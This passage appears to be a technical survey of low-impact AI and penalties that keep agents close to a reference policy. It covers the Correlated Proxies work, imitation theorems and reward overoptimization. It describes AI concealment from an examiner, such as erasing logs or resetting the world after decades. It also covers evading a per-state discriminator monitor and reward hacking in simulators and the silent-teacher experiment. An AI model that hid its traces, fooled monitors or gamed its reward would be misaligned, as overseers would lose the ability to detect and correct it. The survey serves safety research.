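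R is close to 0 for an AI that reorganises the world, because it leaves traces everywhere and a tiny sample reveals it, and close to 1 for an AI that changes little, because it is hard to find. Since R falls as impact rises, subtracting μ · R, as the general formula requires, would reward the AI for being conspicuous. The penalty therefore needs a measure that rises with impact, such as 1 − R.

In the shop example, suppose the slice is a record of 100,000 emails and the clerks offer refunds in 1% of them. If an agent offers refunds in 2%, the expected likelihood ratio passes 10 at 230 emails, so R is 0.0023. If the agent offers them in 1.1%, the ratio passes 10 at about 22,800 emails, so R is 0.23.

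The expected ratio grows faster than the ratio in a typical record. The 2% agent typically needs about 590 emails to produce evidence of 10 to 1, but a few records with unusually many refunds have huge ratios and raise the average. When the AI is on, the expected ratio in favour of X equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, which is based on squared probability ratios and is therefore very sensitive to rare but conclusive traces. If an AI has a 1% chance of causing something that would otherwise happen one time in a million, the expected ratio is about 101, even though an examiner would usually see nothing odd.

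### Whether concealment pays

When a penalty depends on what an examiner could find, the AI gains by removing traces. Armstrong published an earlier version of the proposal in a 2013 post, *Reduced impact AI*, and a reader objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the fiftieth putting everything back.

Armstrong replied that the AI would have to deceive an intelligence greater than its own. It would need to return materials to where they would have been, reproduce 49 years of art and engineering, and create people with false memories of a normal history. It would also have to deal with the light that had already left Earth, which it might catch with mirrors around the solar system, but then it would have to hide the mirrors. He suggested that the examiner could have more precise data about distant regions than about nearby ones, which would make the deception even harder.

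The reader agreed that hiding 49 years of history would be very difficult, but pointed out that the AI could make it easier. In Armstrong's example, people ask the AI where to aim a laser at a comet that is about to hit Earth. The AI could let the comet break up into a dust cloud that hides Earth from the rest of the universe for decades, and would then only have to reset Earth. Armstrong found this interesting and said he would have to think about it more. They also discussed examining the whole period between 50 and 60 years after the start instead of a single moment. The reader wanted the examination to begin much sooner, while Armstrong preferred a long delay so that all traces of what was in the AI's room would disappear first.

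Armstrong's reply is convincing for large and lasting changes, which leave more traces than any agent could remove. It is weaker for harms that leave few traces. The same reader observed that the AI could simulate people without restriction. Armstrong's plan requires the AI's memory to be overwritten after an hour, which would erase any evidence that it had mistreated them.

Suppose the shop's agent pays a friend and then erases the log. Erasing the log increases a KL penalty on actions, because the clerks hardly ever do it. Under the undetectability measure, it reduces the penalty if it removes evidence that the examiner would otherwise have had. Deceiving the shop's owner is not enough to reduce that penalty, because the examiner also sees the friend's bank balance. But the agent relies on its own estimate of the examiner's abilities, and if it underestimates them, it will try to hide things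 that a real investigator could find.

### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

An AI that no one can detect is not much use. It couldn't save Earth from a comet, for example, because everyone would notice. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that lowering μ step by step until the AI does something is risky, because it might do nothing at a million settings and something dangerous at the next. There may be no safe setting, since news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy and the development of later AIs.

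The main remedy is to exempt one output, O, by comparing P(future | X, O) with P(future | ¬X, O). If the AI is off (¬X), random noise writes the message instead, and the comparison uses the rare case in which the noise produces the same message. The penalty then covers only what the AI does apart from sending the message, so it does not make the message itself safe.

A reader of *Reduced impact AI* pointed out that random noise would produce a given one-kilobyte message with a probability of 1 in 2⁸¹⁹². The AI might find it more plausible that aliens had written the message, and would then minimise its impact on a world quite unlike the real one. The reader suggested asking the AI for one bit at a time to avoid this.

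Another remedy resembles quantilization. The AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. People later announce whether the stock beat all the others, as a random pick would one time in a thousand. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce that it did. The AI can therefore reliably pick the winner, but it can't change what the world looks like after a winning pick without being penalised. If it succeeds perfectly, the outcome is the baseline conditioned on a lucky pick. A quantilizer with q = 1/1000 would have the same effect, with a divergence from the baseline of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats.

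Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest dividing a task between two AIs. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI supplies the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate, and each considers only the case in which the other is off. One coordinate alone would miss the asteroid, so each AI counts its own impact as low, but together they save Earth. For the same reason, a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact, which they list as a known issue.

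### Reachability and attainable utility

Some later measures compare what remains possible instead of comparing whole worlds. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing at its latest step. The measure counts only losses of reachability and averages them over all states. Suppose each state counts as either reachable or not, and half of the states the shop could otherwise have reached depend on its order records. The penalty for permanently deleting the records is then one half.

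Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed, uses a similar baseline. It compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals after acting with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing, and penalises differences in either direction. An agent that obtained the password to the shop's bank account would incur a penalty before spending anything, because the password would help it with many goals.

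Both measures compare an action with inaction in the same situation and ignore how often a reference policy would have taken that action, so neither is a distance between policies. An agent incurs a penalty for deleting a record even if it behaves exactly like the clerks. It can also differ from them in every action without a penalty, provided its actions leave open the same options as inaction would. These measures therefore don't limit detectability. An agent that writes its emails in verse incurs no penalty, although a reader could tell from the first email that it isn't a clerk.

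### How small changes in behaviour add up

An agent's actions affect the situations it meets later, so slight changes in its actions can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the clerks close each open customer account with a probability of 1% per month, the agent does so with a probability of 2%, and nobody reopens closed accounts. The divergence is 0.0039 nats per month for each open account. After 100 months, the clerks would have closed 63% of the accounts and the agent 87%.

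The divergence over an account's whole history is 0.17 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, no outcome's probability can then differ by more than 29 percentage points, and the actual difference is 23. But a developer who looks at the monthly average over 100 months sees only 0.0017 nats and may not realise how much has changed.

Some researchers compare policies by their occupancy measures, over either states or state-action pairs. Kosoy's quantilal control caps the ratio between two policies' occupancies. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, instead penalises a divergence between them.

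The paper proves that for a very broad class of penalties on the average divergence between action probabilities, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalised score but lowers the true utility. The example in the proof works much like the account closures and has four states. The proxy reward agrees with the true utility in the first two. The third has high true utility and low proxy reward, and the fourth has the reverse. Moving from the third state to the fourth is irreversible. The reference policy does so occasionally, and the agent does so twice as often.

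If the correlation between the two rewards is 0.5 and the horizon is long, the agent gains 0.083 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses as much true utility. The average action divergence shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, but the total over the whole episode does not.

### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared bound

Designers usually choose a proxy reward by picturing ordinary behaviour and finding a reward that tracks what they want under it. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. *Correlated Proxies* formalises this by defining a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation, ρ, with true utility over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ without limit. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true utility than the reference policy does.

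The paper's main result is

gain in true utility ≥ (1/ρ) · ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ).

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, each in units of its own reward's standard deviation under that policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, Σ (p(x) − r(x))² / r(x), where p(x) and r(x) are the shares of time the agent and the reference policy spend on state-action pair x.

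To prove this, the paper treats the proxy reward as ρ times the true utility plus an error with mean zero and variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure can raise the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and χ². The error can therefore explain at most √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) of the gain in proxy reward, and any gain beyond that must come from true utility.

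Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. The error can then account for a gain of up to 0.3 in proxy reward. If the proxy reward rises by 0.4, the true utility must rise by at least 0.125, but if it rises by only 0.2, the bound guarantees no improvement. The same inequality limits the gain in proxy reward to 0.5, so the agent needs more than 60% of the largest possible gain before the bound guarantees any improvement, or more than 95% if the correlation is 0.3.

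In the four-state example, the penalty is 0.144, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083. An agent that maximised the bound would therefore reject that policy and keep the reference.

The bound requires that the agent never visits a state or takes an action that the reference policy never would. It is vacuous if the error's variance is infinite, which can happen when errors are heavy-tailed. The paper also shows that for any correlation below 1, there are environments in which better policies exist but the bound never rises above zero. In those environments, an agent that maximises the bound does no better than the reference policy, but it doesn't hack the reward either.

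Chi-squared penalises large probability ratios far more than KL does. Raising an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds 0.08 nats to KL but about 100 to chi-squared.

The paper's training method is occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). Developers can't usually calculate an occupancy measure, so ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference's. An ideal discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's occupancy to the reference's. ORPO then lowers the agent's reward wherever this ratio is high. The discriminator works like the shop owner's likelihood-ratio test, except that it is applied to each state and action separately. ORPO is therefore close to a low-observability objective, with the discriminator as the observer.

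An agent can go undetected by this observer and still be obvious to one who sees the whole record. Suppose it offers a refund in every hundredth email. Its share of refunds is 1%, the same as the clerks', so if the state doesn't include a count of emails, the occupancy divergence is zero. But the clerks would rarely produce such a regular pattern, and an owner who suspected the pattern would gain 5.6 nats of evidence from every hundred emails.

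### The experiments

*Correlated Proxies* tests penalties in four realistic settings.

- In a traffic simulator, the agent controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a highway. The true utility depends mainly on short journeys, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Without a penalty, an agent's car stops on the slip road for good, so that the highway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars.
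- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown. The proxy reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true utility is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy reward puts the cost of insulin first.
- In the language-model setting, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy reward for a model with 1.4 billion. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for true utility.

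The reference policies for the first three imitate a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and a standard insulin controller, respectively. For the language model, the reference is the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the median true utility over five training runs, with each kind of penalty at its best strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

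| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
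| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| Reward equal to true utility | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The case for occupancy penalties is strongest in the glucose simulator. Penalties on actions left the agent slightly worse than the reference policy, whereas a chi-squared occupancy penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on true utility. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is close to the reference in its actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic simulator, only the occupancy penalties clearly improved on the reference, and the best of them closed about a fifth of the gap.

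The traffic results are less clear. The KL penalty on actions already closed 70% of the gap, compared with 84% for chi-squared on states and actions. Chi-squared on states alone did much worse than either, and KL on states alone varied greatly between runs.

The evidence for using chi-squared rather than KL is weaker than the evidence for penalising occupancy rather than actions. With a penalty on states and actions, chi-squared did better than KL in all three simulators, but by much less than the gain from switching to occupancy in the glucose task. In the pandemic simulator, KL on states had the best score. For the language model, chi-squared's advantage was 0.13 points, while the standard deviation between KL runs was 0.27.

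These comparisons use the penalty strength with the highest true utility, which developers couldn't identify in practice. The paper also finds that the occupancy and chi-squared penalties tend to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters more to developers who have to guess the strength.

The language model has no separate occupancy results because the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent there. If a whole response counts as one action, the agent can't influence which prompts it receives, so only its action probabilities can differ from the reference policy's. If each token counts as an action, the state is all the text so far, and only one series of tokens leads to it. The KL between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the KL at each token. This also holds for a correspondence with unpredictable customers, provided the state includes every email, because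 the probabilities of the customers' replies cancel. The two penalties differ when several histories lead to the same state, as they do for a patient's glucose level, or when developers average the action penalty over time instead of summing it.

### Preparing for the worst reward

ORPO uses one proxy reward and hopes that the true utility is close enough to it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train an agent for the worst true utility that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If G is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, the worst possible gain in true utility is

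ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − G² ).

They split the true utility into ρ times the proxy reward and a component uncorrelated with the proxy. The first component rises with G, while the second can fall only through the part of the divergence that doesn't raise the proxy reward, so the bound subtracts G² from χ². With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and G = 0.4, the guaranteed gain is 0.14, slightly more than the 0.125 from the earlier bound.

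The table compares ORPO with this max-min method. All figures are in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy, whose score is set to zero.

| Setting | ORPO, true utility | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, true utility | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | −19,600 | 12.7 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | −5,310,000 | 1.3 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
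| Language model | 8.3 | −1.8 | 5.4 | −0.1 |

The max-min method has a far better worst case in every row, but ORPO has higher true utility in traffic and for the language model. A developer choosing between them has to decide how much true utility to give up to protect against a reward that may never occur.

The worst cases are all negative, so neither method guarantees that the agent improves on the reference. A perfect max-min optimiser could always keep the reference policy and score zero, so the remaining shortfall comes from imperfect training. Liu and colleagues get positive guarantees only by also assuming that true utility is a weighted sum of known features. The worst case over such rewards was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they tested the same agents on rewards that used the true utility's features, some of which were absent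 from training.

Liu and colleagues also found that the original ORPO trains its discriminator too little. In traffic, the ORPO agent spent about 0.04% of its time on states and actions that the reference never visited, where a correlation under the reference gives no information about true utility. More training for the discriminator roughly halved this share, and the max-min agent spent no time there. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, the discriminator found no such states for any agent, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

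Both methods need a value for ρ, which developers can't measure without knowing the true utility. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value. In their traffic and gridworld tests, training with ρ set to 0.3 or 0.4 worked best across a range of actual correlations.

### Which guarantees carry over to outcomes

The data-processing inequality implies that a KL budget on an agent's whole trajectory also limits how far the distribution of outcomes can diverge from the reference policy's, including the state of the world 50 years later. A small enough budget therefore makes the agent's effects hard to detect, as Armstrong and Levinstein wanted, and doesn't require a model of physics. But these effects are measured against a world in which the reference policy acts, rather than one in which nothing acts.

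A policy can have a low divergence from the reference and still make a rare outcome much more likely. With a total budget of 0.1 nats, an agent can raise the probability that it deletes a shop's order archive from one in a million to 1.2%. An examiner could barely tell the two policies apart, since the false-alarm and miss rates would still sum to 0.988. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-graining measure would give this change an R of at most 0.012, but their expected likelihood ratio would be about 145, well above the threshold of 10. These figures depend only on how probable the deletion is, and would be the same if the agent deleted a single order instead of the whole archive. Relative reachability would penalise deleting the archive more, because that makes many more of the shop's possible futures unreachable.

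## Whether an imitated reference can be trusted in new situations

KL penalties, ratio caps and occupancy penalties protect people only if the reference policy is safe, and that policy is often a model trained to imitate careful humans. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that stays close to the model also stays close to how those humans would act, especially in situations the training data doesn't cover.

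In a paper that appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitated reference may not be trustworthy in new situations. They prove this for an idealised imitator, run an experiment with a real one, and propose a design for an imitator that would avoid the problem.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

With ordinary distances, two points that are both near a third must be near each other. This follows from the triangle inequality, which KL divergence doesn't satisfy.

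Suppose the shop's clerks never send a customer's address to a stranger, but a model trained on their emails gives this action a probability of 1 in 1,000. KL(clerks‖imitator) is then only 0.001 nats per email, so the imitation looks excellent. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the clerks, because it sometimes does something they never do. If an agent is allowed to diverge from the imitator by 1 nat on a single email, it could send the address 22% of the time.

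Imitation training controls only one direction of the divergence, KL(clerks‖imitator), which it reduces by making the clerks' recorded emails as probable as possible under the imitator. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves, under certain conditions, a bound on this quantity that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But KL(clerks‖imitator) is an average over what the clerks do, so actions that only the imitator takes barely affect it. If one of those actions earns a high reward, reinforcement learning will make the agent take it more often.

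Even a well-trained imitator can err. After 1,000 emails without a leaked address, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian estimate, still gives the next email a 1 in 1,002 chance of containing one. More such emails lower this chance if the next email resembles the earlier ones.

### The theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns situations where past emails give no guidance. Their Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many models of the clerks, weighting each model by its prior probability and its fit to the record. The models are all the computer programs that could generate such behaviour, and a program's prior weight halves with each extra bit of length. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

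Some events have never happened, such as the shop's first email in Welsh. Any program that predicts the clerks well can be extended to make the same predictions until the first Welsh email and then do whatever earns a near-maximal reward. The longer program needs Δ extra bits to specify the event, the reward function, the level of reward to aim for, and a general planning procedure.

The longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both programs made identical predictions about every email so far, so the record can't change this ratio. The same construction works for every program in the mixture. When the Welsh email arrives, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts that the clerks will start to maximise the reward. For any series of actions from then on,

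imitator's probability ≥ 2^(−Δ) · reward-maximiser's probability.

Taking logarithms gives

KL(reward-maximiser‖imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats.

The published theorem divides by log 2, which gives a looser limit in nats than the proof does. The limit covers everything the agent does after the event, however long it continues. It doesn't depend on how the clerks behave, so it holds even if they would never do what the reward-maximiser does. Because the limit applies to every series of actions, not only to the average, a ratio cap on whole plans has the same weakness once the cap exceeds 2^Δ.

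The agent can follow the imitator exactly, using none of its budget, until something simple and new happens, and then switch. If Δ is 1,000 bits, switching uses at most 693 nats. With a penalty of β = 10 per nat instead of a budget, an agent that gains one point of reward per email by switching makes up for the penalty after about 6,900 emails.

The theorem is less alarming for small budgets. Ten nats cover only about 14 bits of extra program, and a planning procedure surely needs more, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent with 10 nats could switch to one. But even a strict per-token budget adds up to a large total over a long lifetime. Ziegler and colleagues allowed a third of a nat per token, and at that rate an agent would accumulate 693 nats in about 2,100 tokens.

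Whether the switch is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent must behave unacceptably to get near-maximal reward, for example because it could get that reward permanently only by taking control of its own reward signal.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The length of the archive doesn't appear in the bound, so a larger archive doesn't by itself make the imitator safe. More data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest new event in their second month.

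The complexity of the simplest event yet to occur provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the record has reached length T", because some enormous values of T have very short descriptions. Such a T could lie far beyond any agent's lifetime, which makes the formal result less relevant in practice.

Powers of two show that growth is slow even without such a long wait. After a million emails, the next power of two, 2²⁰, is coming up soon and can be described by its exponent, 20. After a trillion emails, the next is 2⁴⁰, and writing 40 takes only one more binary digit than writing 20. For this family of events, a millionfold increase in data therefore raises the safe budget by only about a nat.

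When circumstances are genuinely new, the record doesn't show what the clerks would do, so it is reasonable for an imitator to seriously consider a change of behaviour, even if doing so at the 2²⁰th email may seem absurd. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reference was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward.

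Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats per 256-token episode and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because its agent hadn't learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others.

The remaining agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges used so few tokens that many fit into an episode. With 20 nats, the agent could make mutual silence routine and also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. For the other agent, 10 nats was too little to change the spacing as well, and it stayed silent only some of the time.

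GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the less optimised policy won. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

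Cohen and colleagues also trained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, but the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so the agent can keep giving empty replies while adding almost nothing to the total divergence.

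The experiment shows that an agent with a modest budget can push a real language model into simple, undesirable behaviour. It is weaker evidence that Mixtral misrepresents the people it imitates. With 10 nats, an agent can make a behaviour nearly certain if the reference produces it once in 22,000 episodes, so a perfect imitation would have allowed the same result if one real teacher in 22,000 behaved this way. Cohen and colleagues think that rate is implausibly high, given that the student says things like "I didn't want to bother you", and infer that the agent diverged from real conversations by more than 10 nats. This is a guess, because nobody knows the true rate. Mixtral's training text may also have included broken transcripts with blank turns, in which case its prediction of continued silence could be accurate.

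The experiment also leaves out two parts of the theorem. No unprecedented event triggered the switch, and silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem concerns complicated behaviour that has a short description because it maximises a simple reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the second gap and say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

### An imitator that asks for help

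The remedy proposed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) is an imitator that underestimates every action's probability. It learns from a person who remains available. At each step, it keeps the models of that person whose weight meets a threshold set by α, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the leftover probability, it asks the person to act.

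Suppose a customer writes on behalf of a dead relative, and two models of the clerks remain plausible. One predicts a standard reply 70% of the time and a referral to a manager 30% of the time, and the other predicts 20% and 80%. The imitator sends the standard reply 20% of the time, refers the message 30% of the time, and asks a clerk the other 50%.

If the true model of the clerks is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the clerks do. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only raise the divergence from it, so for every agent

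KL(agent‖clerks) ≤ KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator).

A budget measured against this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured against the clerks, and it still rules out anything the clerks would never do. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes can't act. In the example, the probabilities of the imitator's actions sum to only one half, so an agent that had to act would diverge from the imitator by at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent ask for help instead of acting.

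Requests become rarer with time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum over an infinite lifetime. The total number of requests can still be infinite. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the bound, and the agent would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

In a toy experiment, the imitator learned from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, with about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's bound is much looser. If all the models start with equal weight, it limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help to about 10⁵⁰, which no run of realistic length could reach. The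 guarantee about requests is therefore useful mainly for the distant future.

### Objections to the theorem and the remedy

Cohen and colleagues address the objection that nobody trains agents against Solomonoff induction. They answer that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a warning about predictors that become more careful and open-minded. They also cite the view that neural networks generalise well because they, too, favour short programs. This makes the theorem relevant, but it doesn't establish how much probability a particular network gives to strange behaviour in a new situation, which could be less or more than the ideal imitator would give.

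Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other objections to Cohen and colleagues' paper. One wrote that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this in the paper, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible performance.

Another reader argued that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. The first reader disagreed, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. If the first reader is right that reward generalises further than behaviour, the remedy of an imitator that asks for help will block many good plans along with the bad ones.

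Another suggestion was to compare the agent with the imitated reference at several scales, from single tokens to summaries of whole conversations. A summary might reveal strangeness that the imitator's token probabilities miss. This would be unnecessary if the reference were the real people, because a limit on relative entropy over the full record also applies to every summary, by the data-processing inequality.

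### Later attempts

When Cohen and colleagues published, no tractable version of their pessimistic imitator existed. They suggested that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but were reluctant to rely on this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) gives a practical reason for caution. In some experiments, disagreement among the models often stayed below the alarm threshold, so the agent received an almost uniformly positive signal.

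*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that developers can run on existing models. It outputs only text to which several models give similar probabilities, and otherwise abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models. The developer chooses R and s, and doesn't need to know which models are safe. But language models can give long texts such different probabilities that the method may almost always abstain.

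Another approach is to stop when the imitation becomes unreliable. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) compares a learned policy with "validators", other policies that fit the same demonstrations. In the deterministic case, the agent stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the learned policy. The stop is late if a rival policy would have disagreed before any validator did. If the rival and K validators come from the same distribution, by symmetry this happens at most one time in K + 1. About 100 validators therefore bring the rate of late stops on the sample below 1%, however long the task is.

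The method needs records of the situations experts encounter in the new setting to choose the validators, but it doesn't need records of their actions. A shop expanding abroad might have such records, but nobody has them for an event that has never occurred. Goel and colleagues also study only imitation, without an agent that searches for gaps in the imitation that it could exploit for reward.

Some reliance on help seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the rate of requests and the shortfall in avoiding catastrophe can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result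 to agents that also seek reward, assuming that knowledge carries over between similar situations.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the logic of the original theorem to make an agent cautious. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a very low reward of −L. When something simple and unprecedented happens, a short program that predicts −L from then on fits the past perfectly, so the agent can't dismiss it. If L is large enough, the agent's expected reward falls below a threshold and a trusted mentor takes over.

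If L is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor does. But the L the proof requires doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, and the bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. Covering disasters that take ten more bits to describe therefore raises both L and the bound about a thousandfold. The agent maximises reward most of the time instead of staying close to its mentors, so the guarantee doesn't limit its KL divergence from them. The design is also uncomputable, blocks harmless novelty, and might not stop the agent from building a successor without the same restraint.

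### What would settle the question

The most direct test would replace the trusted people with a policy whose probabilities are known, such as a second language model. Developers would train an imitator on samples of that policy's behaviour, train an agent to earn reward within a KL budget around the imitator, and then measure the agent's divergence from both the imitator and the original policy. Cohen and colleagues could measure only the divergence from the imitator. Repeating the test with more data, better imitators and increasingly unfamiliar situations would show whether the gap between the two divergences closes. If it closed in familiar situations but not in new ones, that would be evidence that the theorem matters in practice.

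The same set-up could test approximations of the pessimistic imitator. The imitator's guarantee fails wherever it gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy does. Random samples would rarely include the worst cases, so developers would need to train an agent to find them. They would also need to record how often the imitator asks for help during that search.

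## Which reward errors a KL penalty contains

Even when the reference policy is sound, people disagree about how well a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward. Defenders argue that a reward is most accurate for behaviour like the reference policy's, so an agent that stays close to that policy can't do much damage by following a faulty reward. Critics answer that even a tiny divergence allows a huge error, and that a penalty limits how far an agent moves without making it move in the right direction.

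Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show why optimisation needs some limit. In their example, two trains approach a railway junction, and each can go straight on or turn. The agent values three of the four outcomes as people do, but values the fourth, a crash, at 1.0 instead of 0. Sending both trains straight on has a value of 0.9, so an agent that optimises without limit causes the crash. They prove that in any finite world where people rate no outcome as perfect, an error about one outcome can be enough to produce the worst result.

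Suppose that human signallers almost always send both trains straight on and cause a crash once in a million times. An agent with a KL penalty for deviating from the signallers' policy multiplies the odds of a crash, relative to going straight on, by exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.05 this factor is about 7, so crashes remain very rare. At β = 0.01 the agent causes a crash about 2% of the time, and at β = 0.005 nearly always. The penalty contains the error only if β is large enough relative to the reward the agent can gain from the error.

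### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as an agent moves away from its reference policy. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward and called them the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on this model's choices between pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against each proxy using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

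The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to each case, the curves are

best-of-n: gold reward = d · ( a − b · d )

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · ( a − b · ln d ).

The improvement falls back to zero at four times the KL of its peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats. The second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

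Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL, the penalised agents had higher proxy rewards but no measurable advantage in gold reward. This is consistent with the theory, in which the penalty maximises proxy reward for a given KL but guarantees no gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also limited how much the policy changed at each step, which slowed the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty.

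"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a KL budget that works for one method may be wrong for another.

A developer who wants to stop at the peak needs to know roughly where it is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the agent learns about them only from M comparisons. The largest possible gain in true reward is then roughly

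σ · √( 2 · min( KL budget, ln M ) ).

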